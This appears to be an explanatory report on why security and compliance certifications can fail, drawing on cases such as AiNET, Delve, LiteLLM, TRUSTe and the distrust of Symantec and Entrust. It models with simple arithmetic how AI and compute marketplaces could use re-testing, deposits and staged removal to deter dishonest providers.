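The main certification schemes all have some check on certifiers. Accreditation bodies inspect the firms that issue ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, and accounting firms review each other's SOC 2 work. A certificate can still mislead buyers if the certifier does not exist, the auditor never inspects the provider, the auditor earns more by being lenient, or weak providers are the keenest to buy certificates. The best evidence for a remedy comes from a trial of pollution audits in India. Auditors there were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely when someone other than the plant chose them, paid them and re-measured some of their results.

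### The Uptime Council letters

From 2012 to 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) paid about $10.7 million to use a data centre in Beltsville, Maryland. AiNET, whose chief executive was Deepak Jain, ran the centre. The contract required the building to meet at least Tier III of an industry standard for data centres, according to Peoples Gazette's *AiNET, CEO settle with U.S. SEC over submitting claims for data centre* (2026). The SEC received letters certifying that experts from an "Uptime Council" had inspected the building and rated it Tier IV, the highest level.

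The US government alleges that the Uptime Council was not an operating company and never inspected anything. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Data Center Company CEO Indicted for Major Fraud and Making False Statements*, the indictment accuses Jain of creating the Council and drafting the letters himself. The Council's name resembles that of the Uptime Institute, a real organisation that certifies data centres. DCD's *IT firm boss charged with fraud over false data center Tier IV* reports that the SEC had problems with the building's security, cooling and power during the contract, and that court papers allege SEC staff could not get in to view the infrastructure.

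No court has ruled on these allegations. A grand jury indicted Jain in 2024 on six counts of major fraud and one of making false statements. His lawyers said that he and his company had fully performed the contract and that there was no evidence of lost or compromised data. Prosecutors then agreed to defer the case instead of taking it to trial. The agreement, filed on January 21, 2026, requires Jain to pay the SEC $1 million in restitution and a $500,000 penalty, and to do 150 hours of community service, according to SEC OIG's *Data Center Company CEO to pay $1M in restitution to the SEC*. Prosecutors normally drop the charges if a defendant keeps to such an agreement.

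In August 2026 AiNET and Jain also agreed to pay $1.8 million to resolve civil allegations under the False Claims Act, which punishes false claims for government money. Their lawyer still disputes the government's account. Lanny J. Davis and Associates' *The Justice Department in its press release allowed the SEC to hide* (2026) accuses the department of letting the SEC conceal "inconvenient and undisputed facts". The $1.8 million may include some of the restitution, so adding up the payments could overstate what the case cost Jain and his company.

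If the allegations are true, the SEC could have avoided the problem by checking whether anyone had accredited the Uptime Council. Accreditation is a formal check that a certifier is competent and impartial. For ISO/IEC 27001, national accreditation bodies examine the certification firms, observe some of their audits, and evaluate each other. For SOC 2, US state boards license the accountants who sign the reports.

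A buyer checking a certifier should start from the accreditation body's list. A link on the certificate is much less safe, because somebody who invents a certifier can also invent its website. A marketplace could do this check once for all its buyers by keeping a list of accepted certifiers and their signing keys. Its software would then reject any certificate that no accepted certifier had signed. This takes very little effort, but an accredited certifier can still sign a report without doing the audit.

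### The accusations against Delve

Delve sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026, an anonymous author who worked for a Delve customer accused the company of faking compliance for hundreds of clients.

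In a proper SOC 2 examination, the company supplies the evidence, and the accountant designs the tests and reaches the conclusions. deepdelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that Delve did much of the work of both. According to the post, Delve gave customers minutes of board meetings that had never happened, wrote the auditors' test results and conclusions in advance, and sent the reports to firms that signed them. deepdelver also says that a new customer could publish a web page listing impressive security measures before doing any work.

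The author's employer was partly to blame. It adopted policies that its staff knew were inaccurate, because they did not have time to rewrite them. It had also bargained Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000, with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a security test included. A customer that mainly wants a document to show its own buyers has little reason to pay more for a stricter audit.

Delve denies the accusations. It says it does not conduct audits. Independent licensed auditors write the final reports, it says, and customers may bring their own auditor. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve describes the supposedly fake evidence as standard templates. deepdelver says that two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, handled nearly all of Delve's clients over six months. Development Corporate reports that Accorp has denied any affiliation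 with Delve.

Delve's explanation could account for similar policies, since customers of the same software may well start from the same text. It is less convincing for test results, which should vary from company to company. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* gives figures from the leaked documents. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 used the same standard text, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports, which cover a period of months, recorded no security incidents, staff changes or customer departures.

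If each company had a 90% chance of such a quiet period, the probability that all 259 did would be

0.9^259 ≈ 1 in 700 billion

Even if the chance for each company were 99%, the probability would be only about 7%, and few young companies go for months without hiring anybody. If the documents are genuine and the count is right, somebody filled in at least some of these results without checking. But the count comes from the accusers, and the pattern alone does not show whether Delve, the auditors or the customers were responsible.

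No court or regulator appears to have decided whether the accusations against Delve are true, but its backers and customers have already acted. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had supported Delve, dropped the company. Within days of its first denial, Delve offered customers free repeat audits and security tests. IANS Research warns that companies that relied on the certificates may be liable if the certificates are flawed. Lazzarotti's *The Delve Scandal*, a commentary from the law firm Jackson Lewis, therefore advises companies not to treat a supplier's SOC 2 report as a formality.

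### Malware in a certified relay program

Developers use the program LiteLLM to run their own relay to more than 100 AI models. In March 2026 the company behind LiteLLM said on its website that it was certified for SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled the earlier certification work.

On March 24, days after the accusations against Delve, attackers published two infected versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The malware sent passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets to an outside address. PyPI blocked the infected versions after about 40 minutes. A week later, developers were downloading LiteLLM about 3.5 million times a day. At that rate, they would download it nearly 100,000 times in 40 minutes, though some of those downloads would be of older, clean versions. The attack did not affect LiteLLM's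 hosted service.

A properly audited company could have suffered the same attack, so the malware doesn't prove that the audit was fake. A SOC 2 report is no guarantee against later break-ins. The attack on LiteLLM came through Trivy, a security scanner that the company ran automatically when it built new releases. Attackers had hijacked Trivy five days earlier, according to its maintainer, Aqua Security. The audit may also not have covered the system that built the releases.

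A buyer can use Bayes' rule to decide how much the attack should change their mind. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the audit was a sham. If companies with sham audits are twice as likely to suffer such an attack, the probability rises to

(2 × 0.5) / (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 67%

If companies with sham audits and companies with real ones are equally likely to suffer such an attack, the probability that the audit was a sham stays at 50%. The attackers came through a tool that careful companies also use, so the attack is fairly weak evidence of a sham audit.

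LiteLLM's own explanation gives stronger grounds for suspicion. The company said it stored permanent release credentials where the hijacked scanner could reach them, shared one environment between tasks, and had not pinned the version of Trivy it used. A good auditor might have questioned all of this. An investigator would need to compare the report with the auditor's working papers and LiteLLM's systems at the time to establish that the audit was false. The report would be false if it described a test of the release credentials that nobody had performed, even if no attack had followed.

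LiteLLM announced on March 30 that it would seek both certifications again, using independent auditors and software from Vanta, another compliance company. The announcement did not mention Delve.

### How accountants check each other

An accounting firm that signs SOC 2 reports must undergo peer review, in which another firm examines a sample of its work. The possible ratings are pass, pass with deficiencies and fail, according to Secureframe's *AICPA Peer Review*. The AICPA, the accountants' institute that sets the SOC 2 criteria, oversees the main peer review programme.

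A CPA firm's first peer review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols, and later ones come about every three years. Lema AI's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* points out that proof of enrolment can look like proof of quality before the first review, when nobody has reviewed the firm. A new firm that signed 1,000 reports a year could sign 1,500 in that time. The firm also normally chooses and pays its reviewer, so the review can have the same conflict of interest as the audit.

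Auditors had complained about rushed SOC 2 work before the Delve accusations. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said of some competitors that "you can compare any five of their reports" and find them identical except for the client's logo. O'Brien and the other auditors quoted lose business to cheaper firms, so they have a financial motive to complain, but a reviewer can test O'Brien's claim by comparing reports.

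In May 2026, the AICPA told its peer reviewers to compare SOC 2 files, without naming Delve. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, examining a single file is often not enough. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly quick audits, may select several files, often about five, from different partners and check whether the risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures are identical. From June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early and help them choose files.

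Five files are enough to catch a firm that copies most of its reports, but not one that copies a few. To notice the copying, the reviewer needs at least two copied reports in the sample. If the firm copies a share c of its reports, the probability of this in a random sample of five is

1 − (1 − c)^5 − 5c(1 − c)^4

This gives 81% if the firm copies half its reports, but only 26% if it copies a fifth. The reviewer could improve the odds by using software to compare all the firm's reports. The firm would have to hand over every report, but people would need to read very little.

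The consequences of a bad review are mostly corrective. A firm may have to change its quality system or pay an outsider to review its finished work. The AICPA's *Proposal to Revise Process for Ethics Enforcement and Peer Review* (2026) would make peer review even more important by sending complaints about work it covers to the firm's current or next review instead of to the AICPA's ethics investigators. The AICPA expects this to fix problems faster, but that is doubtful for a firm that has just passed a review, unless the AICPA brings the next one forward.

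The AICPA has also clarified its independence rules for this kind of work, effective June 15, 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Professional ethics*. Clearer rules should help honest firms that accept referrals from software companies, but they do not change who chooses and pays the auditor.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

An auditor can measure carefully and still report a number that suits the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much of this misreporting is due to the way auditors are hired. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to submit yearly pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Cloud companies likewise choose and pay their FedRAMP assessors, and merchants choose and pay their PCI scanning firms.

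The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants over two years. They randomly picked about half the plants for a new system, which had four features:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could not look for a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever they reported.
3. Independent engineers measured the pollution again at a random sample of plants, usually soon after the auditor's visit.
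4. In the second year, auditors whose results matched the engineers' measurements more closely earned more.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which would be unlikely if the auditors had reported honestly.

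Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the other plants. An honest report gives a plant a reason to change only if the plant expects somebody to act on it, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which the regulator was also most likely to punish.

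The trial is much stronger evidence than a comparison of certified and uncertified companies, because plants were assigned to the new system at random. But the researchers introduced the features as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. A marketplace that copied only the cheapest feature might not get the same result. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

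The results probably apply better to conformance tests than to SOC 2 examinations. A second person can measure smoke from a chimney or answers from an AI model against a limit agreed in advance. A SOC 2 auditor also makes judgements on which honest auditors may disagree, such as whether a control suits the risk. A re-tester can show that a model is probably not the one sold, but would find it harder to show that an auditor should have asked another question.

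### Trust seals and the sellers who want them most

A certifier can be real, diligent and independent, and still certify a worse group of sellers than the market as a whole. Edelman (2011) found this in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications and Search Results*, a study of seals that websites display to reassure visitors. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices.

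Edelman compared lists of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically checked websites' downloads for unwanted software and signed up for their mailing lists to measure the resulting junk mail. SiteAdvisor's data showed that 5.4% of sites with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

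The explanation is adverse selection, which means that an offer attracts the people it is least meant for. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a site that makes money by deceiving visitors may gain a great deal. If the seal is cheap and easy to get, the deceptive site has more reason to apply.

Edelman's figures also show how strict the test would have needed to be. Among 100 certified sites, about 5.4 were untrustworthy and 94.6 were not. To bring the untrustworthy share down to 2.5%, TRUSTe would have had to keep only 2.4 of the 5.4:

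2.4 / (2.4 + 94.6) ≈ 2.5%

The certifier would therefore have had to reject more than about 55% of the untrustworthy sites that it accepted, without rejecting any good ones, for its seal to give visitors any information.

Some of the difference could have come from the kinds of site that sought a seal, since commercial sites that collect personal data have more opportunity to misuse it. Edelman repeated the comparison using only complex commercial sites, and the certified ones were still less trustworthy. Sites with a stricter seal, from the Better Business Bureau, were slightly more trustworthy than average, which suggests that the result depends on how demanding the certifier is.

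TRUSTe also promised to recheck certified sites every year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. Some sites may therefore have kept their seals even though their practices had worsened since they applied.

AI relays have similar reasons to seek weak badges. An established model developer does not need a "model verification passed" badge like the ones Zhang and colleagues saw on relays' pricing pages, but an anonymous relay with prices far below the official ones needs to give buyers a reason to trust it. A marketplace can find out whether its badge has this problem by secretly testing equal numbers of certified and uncertified providers. It should do so before it ranks certified providers higher in its search results, because that makes the badge more valuable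 to a cheat.

### AIUC-1: a certifier that sells insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, in 2025. The standard has more than 50 controls, covering areas including security, reliability and unauthorised actions. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, carries out the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certificate holders qualify for. Schellman was the first accredited auditor.

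The main objection to this arrangement comes from Zack Korman, who says it creates a conflict of interest at every step, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC earns money when an agent passes and may lose a customer when one fails. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings were too high. AIUC's founders reply that rating agencies did not pay when their ratings were wrong, whereas AIUC has to pay insurance claims when a certified agent causes losses.

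The founders' reply is a good one if AIUC keeps most of the risk. Suppose AIUC would earn $20,000 in fees and $30,000 in premiums from a risky agent, and the agent has a 5% chance of causing an insured loss of $2 million. The expected loss is $100,000, so AIUC would lose $50,000 on average by certifying it. But insurers often pass risk on to other insurers. If others took 80% of both the premiums and the losses, AIUC's expected result would be

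$20,000 + $6,000 − $20,000 = $6,000

AIUC would now profit from certifying the same agent. It would also lose nothing in claims from a vendor that bought the certificate without the insurance. These numbers are invented, but anyone judging AIUC's incentive needs the real ones, which AIUC could publish.

Insurance also helps only with losses that lead to claims. A customer will notice and ask for money if an agent deletes their database, but most buyers will never know if a provider answers every tenth request with a cheaper model. An insurer in an AI marketplace would therefore have a strong reason to prevent obvious failures but little reason to prevent model substitution or padded bills.

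Vendors are checked more thoroughly under AIUC-1 than under a simple trust seal. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits, although the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Zeltser warns that a vendor can satisfy some of the safety and society controls with documents alone. A weak vendor would find those controls the easiest to pass.

The vendor also chooses which agent to certify and which auditor to use. AIUC could take over the choice of auditor more easily than most scheme owners could, because it already controls who may audit. Once it has several accredited auditors, it could assign them at random and pay them from a common pool, as in Gujarat. With enough insurance claims to compare, a higher claim rate among one auditor's clients would then probably mean that the auditor was too lenient. When vendors choose their auditors, a higher rate could also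 mean that riskier vendors prefer that auditor.

### What better checks would cost

| Remedy | Main problem it addresses | Likely cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the certifier's accreditation | Certifiers that do not exist | A few minutes, or an automatic check | AiNET shows how it could help, if the allegations are true |
| Comparing several reports by one auditor | Auditors that do not look | About five files per peer review | No measured effect yet |
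| Random assignment and pay from a pool | Lenient auditors | A central fund and somebody to run it | Randomised trial, tested as a package with re-measurement |
| Re-testing a sample of results | Auditors that do not look, and lenient ones | Low for model tests, high for site visits | Same trial |
| Making the certifier insure losses | Lenient certifiers | Capital to pay claims | No measured effect yet for AI |
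| A stricter test for applicants | Weak providers that want a badge | More testing and more honest failures | Edelman's comparison of two seals, which was not an experiment |

An AI marketplace should start with accreditation checks and re-testing, because both are cheap. Re-testing is particularly efficient because a marketplace can catch a bad auditor by repeating only part of the auditor's work. Suppose an auditor has passed 50 providers, ten of them falsely. If the marketplace re-tests ten of the 50 at random, there is about a 92% chance that the sample includes at least one false pass.

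An imperfect test lowers the chance of finding a cheating provider. If the test catches each one 69% of the time, as API-TAIL did in one of its harder combinations, the marketplace has about an 80% chance of flagging at least one. Ten re-tests at the price of the most expensive API-TAIL audit would cost $1.55 in API charges. A site visit to a data centre would cost far more, so the marketplace would have to reserve site visits for high-risk providers or auditors with bad records.

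A provider can fail a re-test even if its auditor was honest. The provider may have changed its model since the audit, as some relays did within three weeks in the tests by Wu and colleagues, or the failure may be a false alarm. The marketplace should re-test soon after the audit and look for a pattern of failures across the auditor's clients before it removes the auditor from its list.

Random assignment is harder to introduce, mainly because providers would have to give up choosing their own auditors. Funding is a smaller obstacle, because providers already pay for audits and a marketplace could collect the same amount as a listing fee and pass it to the auditor it assigns. The fees should be kept separate from the marketplace's own income and managed by someone other than the sales staff. Otherwise the marketplace could quietly favour auditors who pass its most profitable sellers.

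The marketplace's own re-tests also need checking. Researchers, buyers and competing marketplaces could check them if the marketplace published its old prompts and the answers it received.

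## When does losing a certificate change a provider's conduct?

The threat of losing a certificate deters a provider from cheating if the expected loss is larger than the gain. Often it is smaller, because an expelled provider can return under a new name, or because so many customers depend on the provider that nobody expects the certifier to expel it. Card companies have reduced the first problem with a shared list of expelled merchants, though a merchant listed by mistake has little chance of getting off it. Browser makers dealt with the second by removing two large certificate authorities, Symantec and Entrust, in stages.

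### A simple model

Suppose a provider gains an amount g in each month that it cheats. The certifier catches it with probability p each month, and the provider then loses L, which is mostly the profit it would have made from future customers. If the provider cares only about its average profit, it has no reason to cheat when

pL > g

Suppose a provider gains g = $20,000 a month by cheating, has a probability p = 0.2 each month of losing its certificate, and would lose L = $150,000 if that happened. Its expected loss is $30,000 a month, so cheating does not pay. But if the provider can register a new company and rebuild its business for $30,000, it never loses more than that. The expected loss falls to 0.2 × $30,000 = $6,000 a month, and cheating earns an average of $14,000 a month.

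The certifier could respond by catching more cheats, but it would have to catch this one with a probability of more than 67% every month. Otherwise the loss has to exceed g/p, which is $100,000. The cost of returning supplies $30,000 of that, and there are several ways to add the other $70,000:

- **Verified legal identity.** An owner who has to prove who they are can't return without finding someone else to front the new company, which costs more than a new name and website.
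- **A deposit.** The marketplace holds $70,000 and keeps it if the provider cheats.
- **Delayed payment.** If the provider sells $40,000 of services a month and the marketplace pays two months late, it always holds about $80,000 that the provider could forfeit.
- **Liability to buyers.** At p = 0.2, a cheat lasts five months on average and gains $100,000. Refunding all of that would cancel the gain, and the cost of returning would turn it into a loss. But buyers need records that show when the cheating began, and the provider must still have the money.
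- **A shared list of expelled firms.** Other marketplaces also refuse the owner, so returning becomes much more expensive.

Identity matters most for anonymous sellers. Four of the unofficial API sellers described earlier have closed. When one closes, a buyer usually cannot tell whether the same people have opened a new shop.

### How compute marketplaces use deposits

Several marketplaces for computing power require a deposit, usually called a stake, in their own digital tokens. They define and prove faults in different ways.

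io.net, the marketplace that fake processors flooded in 2024, bases the deposit on the hardware. According to its *Staking* page, the amount is 200 tokens per GPU, multiplied by a factor that is higher for chips that earn more. Eight H100 chips with a factor of 10 require 8 × 10 × 200 = 16,000 tokens. Besides faked hardware, the grounds for a penalty include compromising data and providing "inadequate service", a term the page does not define. If the supplier objects, io.net's support staff present their technical evidence. If the supplier does not appeal or loses, io.net destroys the tokens, so the penalty does not compensate the customer. The deterrent also weakens whenever the token's price falls.

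Aethir, another GPU marketplace, defines faults more precisely. According to its *Slashing Mechanism*, a program on each server sends a message every minute, and missing messages count as downtime. A provider whose rented machine is online for 95% to 99% of a month owes 10% of its service fee. If the machine is online for less than 70% of the month, the provider owes the whole fee and its whole deposit. It also forfeits the whole deposit if the hardware performs below its declared specification. The money goes into a pool that compensates customers, and the provider can't withdraw its deposit or earnings while a penalty is pending. Because the program runs on the provider's own server, the messages are better evidence that the program is running than that the customer is getting good service.

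*EigenAI* (2026) describes a service of the same name that answers requests with AI models. When an answer is disputed, a committee re-runs the request inside enclaves and compares the result with the original answer byte by byte. If at least two-thirds of the committee agree that the answers differ, the provider loses deposit money, which goes to the challenger and the committee. This comparison gives much stronger proof than a statistical test, but it requires software that always gives the same answer to the same request, which most model services lack.

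The condition for deterrence in *EigenAI* also differs slightly from the simple model, because a cheat keeps the gain only if nobody catches it:

(1 − p)g < pL

With the same numbers, the loss now has to exceed $80,000 instead of $100,000. A marketplace would get the same reduction by withholding the month's gain from a provider it had caught.

Deposits can be small when each false answer earns little. Crynux's *A Practical Verification Mechanism for Decentralized GPU Sharing* calculates that a deposit of about $372 is enough even if 990 of a network's 1,000 machines are dishonest and a false result succeeds 99.97% of the time. These figures fit the same formula with a gain of ten cents per task.

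### When the deposit shrinks

A deposit that deters the first offence may not deter the second. Suppose a provider can gain $20,000 a month by cheating, deposits $200,000, and loses half of what remains each time the certifier catches it. If the chance of being caught in a given month is p = 0.2, the expected loss in the first month is 0.2 × $100,000 = $20,000, which equals the gain. After one penalty the deposit is $100,000, so the expected monthly loss falls to $10,000, but cheating still earns $20,000.

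Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, calculate how much larger the first deposit must be to make up for this. The one-month requirement has to be multiplied by at least

1 + δpα / (1 − δ)

where α is the share of the deposit that each penalty takes. The discount factor δ is roughly the probability that the provider stays in business for another period. With δ = 0.95 and α = 0.5, the multiplier in this example is 2.9, so the provider would have to deposit $580,000. The problem is much smaller when checks are rare and penalties mild. With p = 0.01 and α = 0.2, the multiplier is only 1.038.

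Shang and colleagues applied the model to EigenAI and two similar systems. All three pass the simple test of deterrence, but a provider that always cheated would earn about 1.5% to 8% more than an honest one. They calculated these figures from estimated prices and penalties, so the figures don't show that anyone has cheated this way.

Under Aethir's rules, a penalized machine stops serving customers until its provider has refilled the deposit, so the next penalty is as large as the first.

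A provider might also cheat just before it leaves. io.net returns a deposit 14 days after the supplier asks for it. If a certifier with the same rule audited once a month, a provider could request its deposit right after an audit, cheat for two weeks and leave before the next audit. Shang and colleagues propose keeping part of the deposit at risk throughout the withdrawal period. That period should last longer than the gap between audits plus the time an investigation takes.

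They also propose treating every newcomer with some suspicion and fining it more heavily than a provider with a clean record. An expelled provider that returned under a new name would then lose the benefit of its old record. However, honest newcomers would face the same risk of heavier fines, and the analysis covers only a provider that returns once.

### The card industry's list of expelled merchants

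Mastercard's list is called MATCH (Mastercard Alert To Control High-risk Merchants). Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025), a bank that stops serving a merchant must add the merchant to the list within five days if the bank has reason to believe that one of the listed grounds applies. These include excessive fraud, illegal transactions and breaking PCI DSS. Every bank must also search the list before it signs up a merchant.

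The search covers people as well as companies. A bank can record up to five owners, and the software compares their names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and identity numbers. It also matches similar spellings, such as "Lee" and "Leigh". If one bank signs a merchant and another bank then lists it, the first can get an alert for up to a year after its search. An owner who registers a new company will therefore probably show up. Owners can still evade the search by using someone else's identity, which is common enough that the list has a separate code for it.

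An entry on Mastercard's list of terminated merchants lasts five years. Mastercard lets banks accept a listed merchant, but according to Stripe's *Terminated merchant files*, most payment processors reject listed businesses automatically. For a business that depends on card payments, a listing can do far more damage than losing one bank account. Visa runs a similar list.

The grounds for removal are narrow. The bank can report that it made the entry in error, or a merchant listed for breaking PCI DSS can show that it now complies. A merchant that has solved a problem with disputed payments has to wait out the five years. In Stripe's example, a business takes 125 Mastercard payments in a month and customers dispute six of them, for a total of $6,250. Those disputes are enough for a listing if the bank closes the account, even if the business later wins all six.

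Appeals are weak because the bank that listed the merchant also decides whether the listing was a mistake. Mastercard requires the bank to answer a removal request within 30 days but does not require an independent review. Visa does not accept appeals from merchants either. The Payments Experts Podcast describes banks that listed merchants for having forbidden products in stock, even without any sales, and then failed to produce evidence of a violation. It adds that merchants' contracts prohibit class actions, so each merchant has to dispute its listing alone.

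Some merchants have won in court. The Supreme Court of South Dakota, for example, upheld a jury's verdict for a merchant that a bank had wrongly put on an earlier version of the MATCH list, according to Dilendorf, a law firm that writes about fighting such listings. Law firms have an interest in publicising these cases, and neither source shows what share of entries are wrong. But a merchant that has to sue to correct a mistaken listing may well close before it wins.

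Mastercard forbids banks from using the threat of a listing to collect debts over minor matters. An AI marketplace would need a similar rule, or it could use the same threat against a provider that wanted to move to a competitor.

A shared list of AI providers should identify their owners. A list of digital wallets would be nearly useless, since a new wallet costs almost nothing. Each entry should also state what the provider did, which service was involved and what the evidence is, so that other marketplaces can judge for themselves. An entry for a fixable fault, such as a wrong setting, should end when a retest shows that the provider has fixed it. Someone outside the marketplace that made the entry should hear any appeal.

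### Removing Symantec and Entrust

A bank can drop a small shop without much harm to others, but browser makers had a harder choice with certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for who controls a web address. If a browser suddenly stops trusting a large authority, visitors to every website that uses its certificates see a warning page.

Symantec's removal began with a post on a public mailing list in January 2017 that questioned some of its certificates. As Google investigated, the number of suspect certificates grew from 127 to at least 30,000, according to a Google notice quoted in ma.ttias.be's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) says Symantec had also let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations.

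The browser makers negotiated the terms with Symantec. Google's Chrome then stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in three steps, listed in Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*. Chrome first rejected certificates that Symantec's old systems had issued after December 1, 2017. In April 2018 it rejected those issued before June 2016, which carried the most risk. In October 2018 it began rejecting the rest, first for a small share of users and several weeks later for everyone.

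Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which gave customers free replacements. Many were slow to switch. SecurityWeek reported that about 3.5% of the million most popular websites still used Symantec certificates in the summer of 2018. *Majority of Companies Prepared for Upcoming Chrome 70 Distrust of Symantec-Issued TLS* (Rowley, 2018) gives a figure of 1% to 2% for September. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, then postponed its own final step in removing trust from Symantec certificates. *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* (Mozilla, 2018) suggests that some site owners had not heard about the removal and others were waiting for the deadline.

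Entrust's original errors were less serious. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) records that about 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to the company's policies. But Entrust knowingly kept issuing faulty certificates and missed the five-day deadline for revoking them, though it had promised to meet such deadlines after similar incidents in 2020. Mozilla asked for a repair plan, and *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024) concluded that the plan's commitments were not meaningfully different from the ones Entrust had already broken. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) also cites six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments.

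| | Symantec | Entrust |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason | Many suspect certificates and poorly supervised issuers | Repeated failure to correct errors |
| First public evidence to Chrome's last step | 21 months (January 2017 to October 2018) | 8 months (March to November 2024) |
| Certificates already in use | Chrome rejected them in two steps | Browsers accepted them until they expired |
| Where customers could go | DigiCert, or any other trusted authority | SSL.com, later Sectigo, or any other trusted authority |

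Entrust's removal was quicker and easier for customers because the old certificates were not dangerous. Chrome rejected only those issued after November 11, 2024, and the older ones would all expire within 398 days, the maximum lifetime of a certificate. Entrust kept serving customers by checking applicants for SSL.com, which issued the certificates and took responsibility for them. In January 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, which by September had moved more than half a million certificates to its own system (Sectigo, 2025).

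### Why removal in stages is a believable threat

A large provider may doubt that a certifier will ever expel it. FedRAMP's approval of GCC High, which agencies already depended on, shows that such doubts can be reasonable. If q is the probability that the certifier actually removes a provider it has caught, the condition for deterrence becomes

pqL > g

Suppose the certifier's only option is immediate removal, and the provider thinks there is a 25% chance the certifier would go through with it. With the earlier numbers, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.25 × $150,000 = $7,500, and cheating pays. Removal in stages lets the provider earn money for a few more months, so the loss might fall to $120,000. But it also gives customers time to move, which makes the certifier much more willing to act. If the provider's estimate of that chance rises to 90%, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.9 × $120,000 = $21,600,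 and cheating no longer pays.

The certifier also has to keep to its deadlines. Site owners who expect a postponement have less reason to switch, and their delay then gives the certifier a reason to postpone. Google went ahead in October 2018 while Mozilla waited, and Google's decision probably did more to make later threats credible.

Even a credible threat of losing a certificate may not change the conduct of a badly organised company, because a penalty works best against a provider that weighs the consequences and can control what it does. Entrust made its promises in 2020, two years after Chrome finished removing Symantec, and still broke them. It told Mozilla that the few people with authority to investigate errors and trigger revocations also had to write the reports and deal with customers. Entrust faced pressure from those customers against revoking certificates quickly. In one earlier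 case, eight of them resisted immediate revocation, some because they froze changes to their systems at the end of the year.

An AI marketplace should find it easier to remove a large provider than a browser does to remove a large certificate authority. If several companies run the same model, the marketplace can send requests to another one without the buyer changing anything. Removal is harder when a provider is the only source of a model or rents out much of the available hardware. The marketplace could then remove it in stages, first blocking new customers, then capping existing customers' use, and ending the listing on a fixed date. If a provider is stealing credentials or inserting malicious code, the marketplace should remove it immediately, because every extra day exposes more buyers.

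### False alarms weaken deterrence

Wrongful penalties are unfair, and they also give providers less reason to be honest. If the certifier wrongly penalises an honest provider with probability f each month, honesty saves the provider only the difference between the two risks. The condition for deterrence becomes

(p − f)L > g

In the original example, f = 0.05 gives 0.15 × $150,000 = $22,500, so cheating is still unprofitable. At f = 0.07, about the worst rate API-TAIL showed on an honest provider, the figure falls to $19,500 and cheating becomes profitable.

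A retest can therefore strengthen deterrence even if it lets some cheats escape. Waiting for two flags in a row, as suggested earlier, cuts f from 7% to about 0.5% if false flags are due to chance. Suppose the retest also clears a fifth of the cheats who would have been caught, so that p drops from 20% to 16%. Then p − f is 0.155, and 0.155 × $150,000 = $23,250, which is enough to deter the provider again.

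The size of the penalty should depend on the strength of the evidence. In simulations by Shang and colleagues, taking a provider's whole deposit made every cheating strategy they tried unprofitable, but an honest provider also lost its whole deposit whenever an audit wrongly failed it. A certifier can justify that penalty after repeating the computation exactly, as EigenAI does, but hardly after one statistical test.

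Suspension gives the certifier time to find out. Inference.net, which is testing a deposit system with worthless tokens, separates the two measures in its *Network Security* rules. A halt temporarily restricts what an operator can do while someone investigates, and only a severe violation leads to a permanent penalty. A marketplace could use a similar procedure:

1. After a first flag, the certifier retests the provider without notice and holds back its payments.
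2. After a second, it stops sending new customers and gives the provider the prompts, the answers and the calculation.
3. The provider has two weeks to reply, for example by disclosing a setting that explains the result.
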